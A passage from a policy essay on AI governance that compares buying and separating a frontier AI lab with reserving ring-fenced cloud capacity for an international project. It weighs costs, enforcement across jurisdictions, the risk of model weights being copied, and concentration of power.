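The argument against separation is that states worried about a company training or releasing a dangerous model can require permission for training and release, whoever owns the company. They would need such a law anyway, because Google or Microsoft could build another frontier model after a separation. Once the law covered every large training run, buying one lab might add little safety for a great deal of money.

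For its own research, the project could use ring-fenced capacity, meaning machines that a cloud company reserves for one user and keeps separate from its other systems. The project's staff would operate the machines and hold the encryption keys. The law would forbid the cloud company from reducing the supply, and a regulator could order it to restore power the same day. A gigawatt would cost about $8.5 billion a year, plus a profit for the cloud company. The total would be much less than 1% of the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026.

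This approach is also closer to what governments are asking for. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely because governments would have to either pay trillions at market prices or face strong legal and political opposition for paying less. Chatham House suggests that a body like CERN could instead "broker access to cutting-edge AI systems" for outside researchers.

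States that want a share of the profits may not need their own lab. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes leaving development in companies, encouraging people and institutions around the world to buy shares, and reducing the risk that governments seize them. Investing this way has become easier since Anthropic listed its shares. But these shares would give other states income without much control, because the founders' special share outvotes all the public shares.

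The main weakness of ring-fencing is that it depends on the authorities in the country where the machines are. If an American cloud company cut off the project, American officials would have to enforce the rule, and they might agree with the company or have ordered the cutoff themselves. Ring-fencing therefore protects the US government's interests much better than Germany's. Another weakness is that inspectors have to recognise a forbidden training run among many permitted ones.

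The case for separation is strongest if one failure could be permanent. A host company or its government would have the most reason to break the rules when a model became far more valuable than anything its rivals had. It would need to copy the weights only once, and no court could reliably get them back. If the chance of such a breach were 3% a year, it would be about 26% over ten years, even if inspectors usually did their work properly. If the project owned the site and employed the operators, the former host would have far fewer chances to copy the weights.

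Separation could also relieve the pressure on the lab to keep selling in order to pay its suppliers. A publicly funded project could delay a release for a year without risking bankruptcy if it had settled the lab's old commitments and its member governments kept paying.

But separation transfers the temptation to the project and its strongest member. The US government could seize an American site whether Amazon or the project owned it. Forethought's 2024 analysis judged, with great uncertainty, that having a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It also raised the question of "What concretely would stop a centralized project from ignoring the checks and balances" once it was powerful enough. Public ownership doesn't answer that question. Sites in several countries and a shared right to stop training would help, but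 they would also slow the project.

A project that mainly tests models and does safety research could probably rely on ring-fenced machines and supervised access. A project meant to be the only developer of frontier models would need its own sites and a limit on everyone else's training. States that haven't decided between the two could start with ring-fenced machines on a dedicated campus and negotiate an option to buy the campus at an agreed price. If they later bought it, their operators, keys and separate network would already be in place.
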